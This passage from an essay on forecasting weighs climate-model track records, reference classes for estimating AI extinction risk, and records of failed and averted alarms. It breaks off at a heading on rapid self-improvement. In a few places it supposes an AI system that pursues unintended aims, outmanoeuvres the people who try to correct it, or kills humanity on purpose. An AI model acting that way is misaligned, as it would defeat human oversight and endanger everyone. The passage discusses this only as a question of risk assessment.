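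They compared each projection with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They called the two consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. The ten included the IPCC's 1990 projection, the source of the 0.03°C a year that Green and Armstrong tested on the nineteenth century.

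A projection can miss because the physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modeller assumed. McKitrick (2020), in a critical discussion of the study, separates the same two parts: how strongly temperature responds, and how much the influences on climate grow. The second depends on economic projections from outside the climate model. To isolate the first, Hausfather and colleagues calculated a warming per doubling of carbon dioxide for each projection and for the observations:

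implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × temperature change ÷ change in human-caused forcing

Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7. When judged by how much warming they projected for a given forcing, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known projection that did better on this measure was the middle scenario of a 1988 study led by James Hansen at NASA. It had projected too much warming, but its temperature response to a given forcing was consistent with observations.

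Whether the correction is legitimate or just excuses failures depends on what the projection was for. Anyone who wanted to know how warm 2017 would be needed the right emissions as well as the right physics, and should judge the projections by the uncorrected result of ten out of 17. But a government deciding whether to limit emissions can change the amount emitted and wants to know how much warming a given amount would cause, so the corrected comparison is the relevant one for that decision.

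Comparing the models' implied response to forcing with observations also revealed errors that comparing temperatures alone missed. Several models from the 1970s responded too strongly because they assumed that the atmosphere would warm at once, ignoring the delay caused by the ocean absorbing heat. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the temperature forecasts came out about right. One 1970 projection matched observations on temperature but not on implied response, so judging it by temperature alone would have overstated how accurate its mechanism was.

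The seventeen projections provide fewer than seventeen independent tests, since three came from the 1988 study and most covered overlapping years of the same warming. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of observations were too few to judge it. They scored the projections against a forecast of zero change and concluded that the models were skilful. This comparison answers Green and Armstrong's demand more directly than Schmidt did in 2007.

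The projections of the early 1970s are better evidence for the mechanism than any of the contests over 1992–2007, when a straight line was enough to do well. Because the linear trend had beaten the Hadley model, a sceptic could object that zero change was too easy a benchmark. That objection does not apply to the early 1970s, when global temperature had been roughly level for three decades and the recent trend also pointed to little warming. The scientists expected warming because carbon dioxide was accumulating, and five of the study's six projections from 1970 to 1975 gave a rate of warming consistent with what followed. The sixth, by Rasool and Schneider in 1971, projected too little.

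### Temperatures since 2008

Green, Armstrong and Soon predicted that temperatures would stay within 0.5°C of the 2008 level. In NASA's record of surface temperature, they stayed in that range through 2022, though only narrowly in 2016 and 2020. The prediction failed after 15 years, when 2023 was about 0.6°C warmer than 2008, and 2024 was about 0.7°C warmer. The starting point was somewhat unlucky, because 2008 was a cool year.

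Fildes and Kourentzes also published forecasts for 2017 based on data up to 2007. The Met Office has since replaced the temperature record they used, so it is better to compare the change in temperature from 2007 than the temperature itself.

| Method | Forecast change, 2007–2017 (°C) |
| --- | --- |
| Linear trend | +0.30 |
| Damped trend (a trend that fades) | +0.22 |
| Neural network with emissions | +0.16 |
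| Average of the methods | +0.10 |
| No change | 0.00 |
| Neural network, temperature only | −0.04 |

Temperatures rose by about 0.26°C in NASA's record. The two trend methods were each within about 0.05°C of that, while the no-change forecast missed by the full 0.26°C. The temperature-only network made the worst forecast, although it had been the most accurate single method at ten years ahead over 1948–2007. A forecast for one year is a small test, but this is another case in which the method with the best long-run record did poorly over the next decade.

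### Armstrong's bet with Al Gore

In 2007 Armstrong also challenged Al Gore, the former US vice president and climate campaigner, to a bet. According to terms Econlib quoted from the bet's website, Armstrong staked $20,000 that a no-change forecast would be more accurate than climate models. Gore declined, but Armstrong kept score from 2008 to 2017 using satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere. He represented Gore's side with warming of 3°C a century, which Wharton Magazine's *A Friendly Bet on Global Warming* describes as the commonly adopted IPCC forecast.

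After five years, the no-change forecast had been closer in 40 of the 60 months. After ten years, Armstrong declared a moral victory. Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says* reported that his forecast had been closer in more months overall, although the warming forecast was closer in the last two years.

This victory is odd because the satellites recorded plenty of warming. HotWhopper (2018), a blog critical of climate sceptics, calculated from the latest version of the satellite data that 2017 was 0.48°C warmer than 2008 and that the decade's trend was 4.48°C a century. That is faster than the warming rate Armstrong had assigned to Gore.

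The no-change forecast could still win because the scoring compared the two forecasts month by month, and both started from the 2007 average. The warming forecast rises by 0.03°C a year. It therefore wins a month only if the temperature is above the midpoint between the two forecasts, which is about 0.015°C above the 2007 average in the first year and 0.15°C in the tenth. If the early years are cool and the warming comes late, the no-change forecast can win most of the months before the warming appears.

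Critics also disputed the terms of the bet. Moyhu (2018), another blog, points out that the IPCC's 2007 report projected surface temperature, with warming of about 0.2°C a decade. RealClimate also objects to the rate and compares monthly scoring over short periods to a random walk. A partisan rebuttal, Daily Kos' *Al Gore would have WON global warming bet math says*, argues that Armstrong started the IPCC line at the wrong level and that correcting this reverses the result. The bet is a poor way to choose between the forecasts if its winner depends on where their lines start.

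Armstrong and his co-authors more or less admitted this in their 2013 reply to Fildes and Kourentzes. They wrote that random variation could quite likely raise temperature by more than 0.015°C a year over the decade, enough for the no-change forecast to lose the bet. By the same reasoning, chance could also have won Armstrong the bet.

HuffPost's *Betting on Climate* describes a simpler bet. In 2008, the retired Exxon-Mobil executive Roger Cohen offered to bet $5,000 that 2017 would be cooler than 2007. Richard Grossman, a Colorado gynecologist, accepted, and Cohen conceded early. This bet also depended on only two years, so it is no better evidence about the mechanism than Armstrong's.

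### Naik's outside view of the climate record

In 2014 Vipul Naik reviewed climate forecasting as part of a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization concerned with risks from advanced AI. *Time series forecasting for global temperature* starts with what a forecaster would conclude from the temperature record alone, without climate science. Naik held that a complicated model that cannot consistently beat simple ones is not ready for forecasting, whatever other insights it offers. He thought climate models had so far mostly failed this test, citing a draft by Green and the slowdown in warming after 1998.

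The slowdown in warming did not last, and the test turned out to be less discouraging than it looked in 2014. Naik had allowed that the warming from carbon dioxide and the natural variation might both be large, so that the models would forecast poorly for a while even though the danger was real. Naik concluded that people would then need to be more certain of the other evidence for how strongly the climate responds. This is a sensible way to treat a mechanistic argument whose forecasts have not yet beaten a benchmark.

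Naik drew lessons for AI, mostly about procedure. Forecasters of AI should learn from other fields and write down their forecasts and reasoning now, because a reconstruction made years later is not a convincing independent test. The climate projections of the 1970s show why recording the reasoning matters. They were published with their assumed carbon dioxide levels, so more than forty years later Hausfather and colleagues could work out which forecasts were right only because two mistakes had cancelled out.

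## Choosing a reference class for AI catastrophe

To get a base rate for AI catastrophe, a forecaster first has to decide which past events count as similar. People have proposed new technologies, new species, asteroid strikes and faulty products. Critics and defenders of climate models could score their forecasts against the same measured temperatures, but nobody has a comparable record for superhuman AI.

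### One event, many frequencies

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a driver will have an accident next year. Suppose also that 5% of drivers in her city had one last year, as did 3% of drivers her age and 8% of people who drive her model of car. The insurer cannot tell from these figures alone which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as long-run frequency, described it in 1949, writing that an event can belong to many classes, "from which different probabilities will result".

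Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer assessing a driver, for example, could look only at drivers of her age, in her city, with her model of car. Each added condition makes the group more like her but leaves less data, until she is the only person in it.

Many philosophers treated this as a difficulty only for those who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that rival accounts also face it if they give any real guidance. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional on something. The insurer's 5% is the chance of an accident given only the driver's city, and the 8% is the chance given only her car, so the two figures do not contradict each other. Hájek conceded that anyone who must act still needs to know which figure to rely on.

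*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), which quotes Reichenbach's passage, argues that there is no real problem, because a probability is a model's prediction and there is no single true value to find. On this view, different classes give different models. That works well enough for an insurer, who can wait a year and see which model predicted accidents better, but nobody can score models of human extinction that way.

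### Five classes and their answers

In 2023 Freitas-Groff worked out the chance of human extinction that several reference classes would each imply for the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears. The table gives the results.

| Reference class | What the survey counted | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, biological attacks, exploding stars and so on | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
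| AI systems so far | Deaths in reported AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Product defects | Recalls and deaths involving cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that might have seemed able to end humanity | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Newly capable species | Species that died out after a more capable one arrived | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

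The mean for species is more than 1,200 times the mean for known threats. The survey's headline range, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, covers different ways of combining and interpreting the classes, so it is narrower than the spread of individual estimates. That range is for extinction by 2070, while the estimates cover the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives. The two periods match only if superhuman AI had arrived at about the time of the survey.

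The method of averaging also makes a large difference. An ordinary weighted average of the five classes gives 3.75%, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, gives 0.03% because a few tiny estimates pull it down. For two estimates of 1% and 0.0001%, the ordinary mean is about 0.5% and the geometric mean is 0.01%. A geometric mean can make sense for several noisy estimates of the same quantity. Here the uncertainty is about which class applies, so someone who gives each of two classes a 50% chance of being the right one should use the ordinary mean.

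The base rate for product defects depends heavily on which outcome is counted. The 58.5% is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, while the chance of dying from recalled meat is about 2 in 10 billion. Neither outcome is much like a failure that kills everyone, and Freitas-Groff gave this reference class little weight. The survey gives equally little weight to extrapolating from AI incidents, where no statistical distribution fitted the few recorded deaths.

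The known threats give the lowest figures partly because the survey included only risks that someone had estimated with some empirical basis, which leaves out the dangers people understand least. Freitas-Groff thinks the result is probably too low for AI, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident, and a system pursuing a goal might do it on purpose. On the other hand, researchers have studied asteroids far more thoroughly than AI takeover, so one could argue that AI should get a lower number until those warning of takeover present more evidence. Counting AI as a single threatening event, rather than a danger that may or may not materialize in a given year, also raises the mean for this class from 0.005% to 0.12%.

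### Counting inventions

For the inventions class, Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which one could tell a story about extinction. None of them caused it. The survey combines that record with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard way to express ignorance about an unknown frequency. It works as if the forecaster had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n inventions, k of which caused extinction, the estimate for the next one is:

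estimated chance = (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

With no extinctions, this becomes 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). Working backwards from the survey's percentages gives the number of cases behind each estimate:

- nine broad categories of invention: 0.5 ÷ 10 = 5.0%
- 81 separate inventions: 0.5 ÷ 82 = 0.61%
- about seven inventions: 0.5 ÷ 7.9 = 6.3%

The last count is an estimate of how many past technologies would have looked threatening, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly link to extinction. All three counts use the same history and the same prior, yet the highest answer is ten times the lowest.

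None of the counts is obviously wrong. Humanity's survival of the rifle is an additional reassuring case if the rifle and the musket are separate inventions, but it adds little evidence if the rifle is only a better musket. Choosing between these counts requires thinking about how a weapon might cause extinction and whether the rifle added a new way to do so.

The prior affects the estimate at least as much as the count does. With no extinctions on record, the 0.5 in the numerator comes entirely from the prior, which starts at a 50% chance of extinction per invention. A forecaster who used a prior of the same weight but started at 1% would replace the 0.5 with 0.01. The estimate would then be 0.1% using the nine categories and 0.012% using the 81 inventions. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the survey's figures as something like an upper bound, since starting at 50% ignores how long humanity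 has already survived.

The survey also calculates, without using a prior, the risk per invention at which an unbroken run of survivals would have only a 1% chance. This risk is 40% for nine categories and 5.5% for 81 inventions. So the history of technology is good evidence against near-certain doom from each threatening invention, but we cannot use it to distinguish a risk of 1% from a risk of 0.01%.

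### Mammoths and apes

The class of newly capable species includes extinctions, but one species, humans, caused nearly all of them. About half of all species of large animals, such as mammoths, went extinct shortly after humans arrived. If humans facing superhuman AI are like those animals facing humans, the base rate is about 50%.

Freitas-Groff then asked which other species count as newly capable. The great apes also use tools and have large frontal lobes. There are eight great ape species today, including humans, and the other seven do not seem to have driven anything extinct. The average for a great ape is therefore 50% ÷ 8, or 6.25%. Across all of the roughly 450 primate species, it is 0.11%.

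Carlsmith has pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice. This may show that greater intelligence rarely gives one species power over another, in which case dividing by eight or by 450 is right. Or it may show that power comes from something only humans have, such as the ability to build up technology over generations, in which case chimpanzees never belonged in the class and the figure stays at 50%. Anyone who picks a divisor has already taken a position on what makes an intelligent newcomer dangerous, which is the question the mechanistic argument is about.

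The same animals are more useful for a narrower comparison. People appear to have killed off 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Eurasia and in Africa, where humans evolved. Freitas-Groff sees an analogy with the worry that AI capabilities might jump too fast for people to adapt. This is still an analogy, but it compares the effects of a single species in different places, so it does not depend on how many apes belong in the reference class.

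Extinction is also a narrower outcome than the argument about AI requires, since people could lose control of the future and survive. The survey's classes put the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control at between 5% and 60%, based on measures such as the land that humans use and the part of the economy that governments spend. These figures are not probabilities of catastrophe, because people hand resources to governments partly by choice, and AI could run much of an economy while people still decided what it was for.

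### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) calls disputes over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected that AI might one day improve itself very rapidly. A commenter had dismissed this idea by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson instead compared it to earlier accelerations in growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and predict a far more radical change. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had resembled their class.

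Yudkowsky was happy to use base rates to predict when students would finish their homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. A forecaster can safely ignore such a student's reasons for thinking this time will be different, because the next essay is another draw "from the same barrel", no more different from the earlier essays than they are from each other. A handful of growth spurts spread over 600 million years do not meet that standard. Yudkowsky objected to people using the success of base rates with homework as a reason to stop listening to arguments about AI.

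Hanson answered in the comments that he had engaged with those arguments at length and was not trying to end the conversation. He thought they should compare how well grounded each side's concepts were, and look at the track record of people who had reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". That was a fair request, because Yudkowsky preferred causal reasoning that led to weak, vague predictions, which seldom fail clearly enough to build a track record. But four growth modes do not provide much of a track record either.

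Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, wanted people to stop using the term "outside view". He had noticed people applying it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias, and even the feeling that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The experiments behind the outside view's reputation were about reference classes, so they didn't support these other uses. Kokotajlo still liked reference classes and most of the other methods, but he wanted people to name the one they were using. One commenter objected that speakers usually make this clear, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough. Either habit would help, because a listener who knows that a speaker has a particular reference class in mind can ask why the speaker chose it.

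### Whether AI extinction has a reference class at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these classes is suitable. They accept that no event has a uniquely correct class and that how well a class predicts an event is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are a very good guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is accurate enough to set a price. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far harder to find a useful class for extinction from AI. In their view, animal extinctions and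 the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A lack of precedent doesn't by itself prevent us from estimating an event's probability. No asteroid has killed off humanity, but scientists can estimate the chance that one will, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. We have no comparably trustworthy way to extrapolate from the small AI failures people have seen to the large one they fear.

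*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds no historical precedents "or even close analogies" for the probability of AI catastrophe. It instead examines how large a risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument at policy. They hold that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's hunch is not one. This is a good reason not to base a law on a 10% estimate. But if AI extinction has no reference class, nobody can use a base rate to show that the risk is negligible either. A sceptic who points out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity is also choosing a reference class, so the same objection applies.

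Freitas-Groff agrees that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large" but finds this less damaging than Yudkowsky does, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of results can still indicate a reasonable range. Freitas-Groff concludes from the survey that the chance of AI catastrophe is more than remote, so concern about it does not depend only on how great the harm would be, and that most classes do not support a chance of extinction above 50%.

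That conclusion relies too heavily on the spread. Several classes can all be wrong if none of them contains the new cause. For example, temperature base rates from each of the ten centuries before industrialization might have agreed closely, but none of those centuries included a rapid rise in carbon dioxide. Freitas-Groff's stronger point is that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In this survey, only the fate of the megafauna gives a chance of extinction around one half or higher. Someone who believes the risk is that high without relying on that comparison needs a mechanistic argument for it.

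### What a usable class needs

A forecaster should choose a reference class before knowing what rate it will give. Kahneman did so when he asked about other curriculum teams without knowing how they had fared. With AI this is nearly impossible, because everyone already knows that mammoths went extinct and that no invention has wiped out humanity. The best substitute is to write down a rule for membership that does not mention the outcome, ask somebody else to apply it, and publish the results for every class tried. The 2023 survey does part of this by reporting a wide range of classes, including ones its author found unhelpful. Someone who cites only past technologies, or only mammoths, reports a single class.

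The class also needs enough resolved cases to support the estimate people draw from it. Under the survey's prior, a record without any extinctions lowers the estimate to 1% after 49 cases and to 0.1% after 499. Reaching 1 in 10,000 would take about 5,000 threatening inventions, each a separate test. Someone who puts the risk from AI that low may be right, but they must be relying mostly on a lower prior or on reasons to doubt the mechanism rather than on the history of technology.

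The hardest requirement to meet is that all members of the reference class share the feature on which the mechanism depends. In the argument about AI, that feature is being able to pursue unintended aims and outmanoeuvre the people who try to correct it. Muskets and asteroids have no aims. Humans had aims and could outwit mammoths, but mammoths did not design humans, whereas developers can at least try to make AI safe. The classes with many cases therefore lack the feature, and the class that has it contains one clear case. A critic who believes that AI will remain a controllable tool can reasonably group it with other inventions, but has to defend that belief with evidence about AI.

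Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will resemble a newly dominant species in the way that matters, and would otherwise treat it like the known extinction threats. Using 50% for the species and 0.005% for the threats, the overall chance of extinction is:

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.005% ≈ 5%

Almost all of that 5% comes from the 10% weight on the species comparison. That weight is a judgment about whether the premises of the mechanistic argument are true, and is not derived from any frequency.

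## When a record of failed alarms should count against a new one

Even with no past arrivals of superhuman AI to count, a sceptic can estimate a base rate for AI catastrophe by using past arguments for disaster as the reference class. People have given many plausible causal accounts of coming disasters, most of which never happened. If careful readers often failed to find the flaws in the accounts that turned out to be wrong, then failing to find a flaw in the argument about AI is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

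This record changes the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Suppose a new alarm has a 1% chance of being true before review, and reviewers then find no flaw in it. A reader who thinks reviewers pass 80% of true alarms and 10% of false ones should use a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the probability to about 7.5%. If history shows that reviewers passed 40% of false alarms, the ratio is only 2 and the probability should rise to only about 2%, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the new alarm.

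### A forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors published a formula for world population in *Science*:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. Von Foerster's team rejected the older fear of famine, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). They assumed, correctly, that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed, and expected their descendants to be "squeezed to death" instead.

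The formula did well for thirty years. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion, so someone who checked it then would have thought it slightly too cautious. But it gives 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Population growth had been speeding up as the population grew, and the formula assumed that it always would, but people started having fewer children.

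### Why plausible alarms fail

A disaster usually needs several things to happen, and the person warning of it may list only some of them. If six steps are needed and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If the person mentions only three of the six, readers will think the chance is 51%.

This arithmetic can also make a danger look too small. The 80% has to be the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, which may be higher than the step's chance considered alone. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of the six steps has a 98% chance if it is hard and a 62% chance if it is easy. Each step considered alone still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all six is 47%. There may also be several routes to the same disaster. If two independent routes each have a 26% chance, there is a 46% chance that at least one leads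 to the disaster.

People also adapt in ways that are hard to list in advance. People who raise alarms tend to leave out the obstacles that would delay a disaster, much as Kahneman's curriculum team left out the troubles that would delay its work.

Finally, alarming arguments get more attention than reassuring ones. Imagine that 100 researchers study a harmless technology and five of them mistakenly find a danger. Only those five have something to publish, so the public hears five independent warnings about something safe. The bias can favor reassurance instead when an industry pays for reassuring research, as tobacco companies did.

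### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Green and colleagues illustrate a mistaken belief that "things have changed" with a bet about metals. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected population growth to make raw materials scarcer and more expensive, while the economist Julian Simon expected them to get cheaper. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, Simon reasoned that when a price jumps, people use less, search for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle, and the price eventually falls below where it started.

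In their 1980 bet, Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose ten years and $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The loser would pay the change in the basket's inflation-adjusted price. Over the decade the world gained more than 800 million people, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 in 1990 dollars, which corresponds to a fall of about 36% in the basket's real price.

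Several researchers have asked who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over other periods. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran it for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Emmett and Grabowski treated it as a financial contract in *Better lucky than good*, and the blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) reports the result of their simulation. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) scored each metal separately. HumanProgress measured prices in hours of blue-collar work.

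| Rerun | Measure of price | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kiel and colleagues, 99 ten-year periods | Adjusted for inflation | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 84 periods of 25 years | Adjusted for inflation | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Emmett and Grabowski, simulation | Simulated prices | 63% | 37% |
| Our World in Data, each metal by decade | Adjusted for inflation | About half | About half |
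| HumanProgress, 110 ten-year periods | Hours of work | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| HumanProgress, 73 periods without war years | Hours of work | 30.1% | 69.9% |

Simon was probably lucky to win on the terms the two men agreed. Of the 99 ten-year periods, the 1980s were among the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side, and 1998–2008 was the best. But the periods overlap and contain only about ten separate decades, so they are weaker evidence than 99 independent periods would be.

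HumanProgress gets a different answer partly because it measures prices in hours of work, and wages rose much faster than consumer prices. Hours of work are a good measure of what a worker can afford, but wages grew for many reasons unrelated to mining, so metals could become more affordable while growing scarcer relative to other goods. HumanProgress also leaves out war years, which helps Simon further because it counts the War on Terror as a war and so removes years from the commodity boom of the 2000s. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, attributes much of the later strength of metal prices to the "China shock" of that decade.

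Simon's better evidence is the long record. According to Our World in Data, the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as it did in 1900, yet prices have fluctuated around a fairly steady level. That is hard to reconcile with Ehrlich's view and is roughly what Simon's four responses would produce, though he expected prices to fall.

Simon won with both a record of falling prices and a mechanism that explained it. Green and colleagues themselves wrote that he had good reasons for expecting prices to keep falling, the main one being human ingenuity. Ehrlich had left that out of his argument.

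Ehrlich's reputation also depends on which of his predictions people count. He said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. He also predicted widespread famines, but food supply per person has risen since the 1980s. After losing the bet, he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another one on 15 trends, including warmer temperatures and more carbon dioxide in the air. Simon declined, comparing it to betting on the condition of a running track instead of the athletes' performances. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak later calculated that Simon would have lost on 11 of the 15.

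### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, used a simple formula to show how growth eats up resources. If reserves would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a fraction r each year, then:

years left = ln(1 + r × s) ÷ r

In 1972, *The Limits to Growth* calculated that known petroleum reserves would last 31 years at a constant rate of use, or 20 years if use grew by 3.9% a year. With that growth, five times the reserves would last only 50 years. The mathematics is correct, but the 50 years ended in 2022 and the world still has plenty of oil. Use grew more slowly than 3.9% a year. Reserves also include only the oil that somebody has already located and can profitably extract, and companies kept finding more.

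*The Limits to Growth* did not present these figures as predictions. Its main tool was World3, a computer model linking population, industry, farming, resources and pollution. In the standard run, growth continues until resources run short, and then industry, food production and population collapse. With resources doubled, pollution causes the collapse instead. Critics objected that the model gave too little weight to technology and to rising prices, which encourage people to find alternatives. Simon made the same objection to Ehrlich.

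The standard run in *The Limits to Growth* puts the peak at about the present, although people often list the book among failed prophecies. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model to fit the last fifty years of data, and it again produced a collapse, between 2024 and 2030. They add that the timing is unreliable and that industrial output data do not yet show a turning point.

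The close fit is weak evidence for the collapse, because until the peak the model mostly predicts growth, as a simple trend extrapolation would. The recalibration reduced the overall error by 18%, but some of the new settings are odd, including one that raises the share of working-age people in the labour force to 102%. Researchers also disagree about which scenario fits best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found the closest matches in the scenario with doubled resources and in one with rapid technological progress, whereas Nebel and colleagues found the standard run slightly closer than the doubled-resources scenario. A fair tally would list the collapse as unresolved and would not count the book as predicting that the world would run out of oil by 1992.

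### Disasters that people averted

Some alarms come true. In 2002 the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* warned that a hurricane could flood the city and trap residents who had no cars, and in 2005 Hurricane Katrina did so. If an alarm about human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. A list of extinction alarms would therefore contain only failures, however large the risk had been.

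Other alarms lead people to remove the danger. In 1974 Molina and Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Laboratory measurements, observations and models later confirmed the link, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without the phase-out. According to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*, two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065, and five minutes of sun in Washington would have been enough to cause sunburn.

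The ozone layer is recovering. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that it would return to 1980 levels by 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica (Down To Earth, *World Ozone Day*). The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), but NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributes this to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

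Suppose that 10 of 100 alarms are about real dangers and that people avert eight of the ten. Only two disasters happen, so a careless count gives the alarms a success rate of 2%. That figure measures how often disaster follows an alarm when people respond as usual, but someone deciding whether to respond needs to know how often alarms are about real dangers, which is 10% of the time.

But anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it. That claim is hard to judge for the year 2000 computer problem. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent some $300 billion or more on repairs, and few serious failures followed. The fault did cause harm at a Sheffield hospital, where a computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong and more than 150 of them received incorrect Down's syndrome screening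 results. But countries such as Italy and Russia started late, spent little and also had few problems. This suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired.

We can't tell from the outcome alone whether an alarm was false or a disaster was averted. Calling ozone depletion an averted disaster requires trusting the chemistry and the simulation, so even a base rate for alarms depends partly on mechanistic arguments.

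### Warnings about AI and predictions that it would stall

AI has its own record of missed dates, among those who expected too much as well as those who expected too little. Here are some of the claims specific enough to check:

- In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build a machine far more intelligent than any person before 2000. Nobody did.
- In 1984 the AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned that inflated hopes for AI would end in a bust. The market for specialized AI computers collapsed in 1987.
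- In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, with the end of the human era soon after. Humans were still in charge in 2023, though Vinge had also said that any date up to 2030 would not surprise him.
- In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. In 2021 hospitals still needed more radiologists.
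- In 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* about threats plausible within five years, including fraud with imitated voices. In 2019 criminals reportedly used a cloned voice to steal €220,000 from a British energy company.
- In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable than its predecessors, though it still made things up, as Marcus had complained.
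- In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would probably run out of high-quality text to train on before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Developers have meanwhile made more use of synthetic data and of training by trial and error, and AI has kept improving.

Seven hand-picked claims cannot establish a success rate, but they show why the same discount has to apply to both sides. Like Ehrlich's prediction about metals, the prediction that training text would run out assumed a limited stock and growing use, and made too little allowance for substitutes. Villalobos and colleagues said that better use of data could change the outcome, but many people who cited them left that out. Someone who dismisses warnings about AI because alarmists underestimate human ingenuity should be equally wary of the next claim that a resource shortage will stop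 AI progress.

Good and Vinge were wrong about when superhuman AI would arrive. Their error is a reason to discount confident dates, but it is weak evidence about what would happen once such a system existed. The warning about fraud was more accurate, partly because it concerned a technique researchers had already demonstrated.

Even a recent warning can be hard to judge. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of strong evidence is consistent with either a false alarm or a delay that gave people time to prepare.

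### Thorstad on rapid self-improvement

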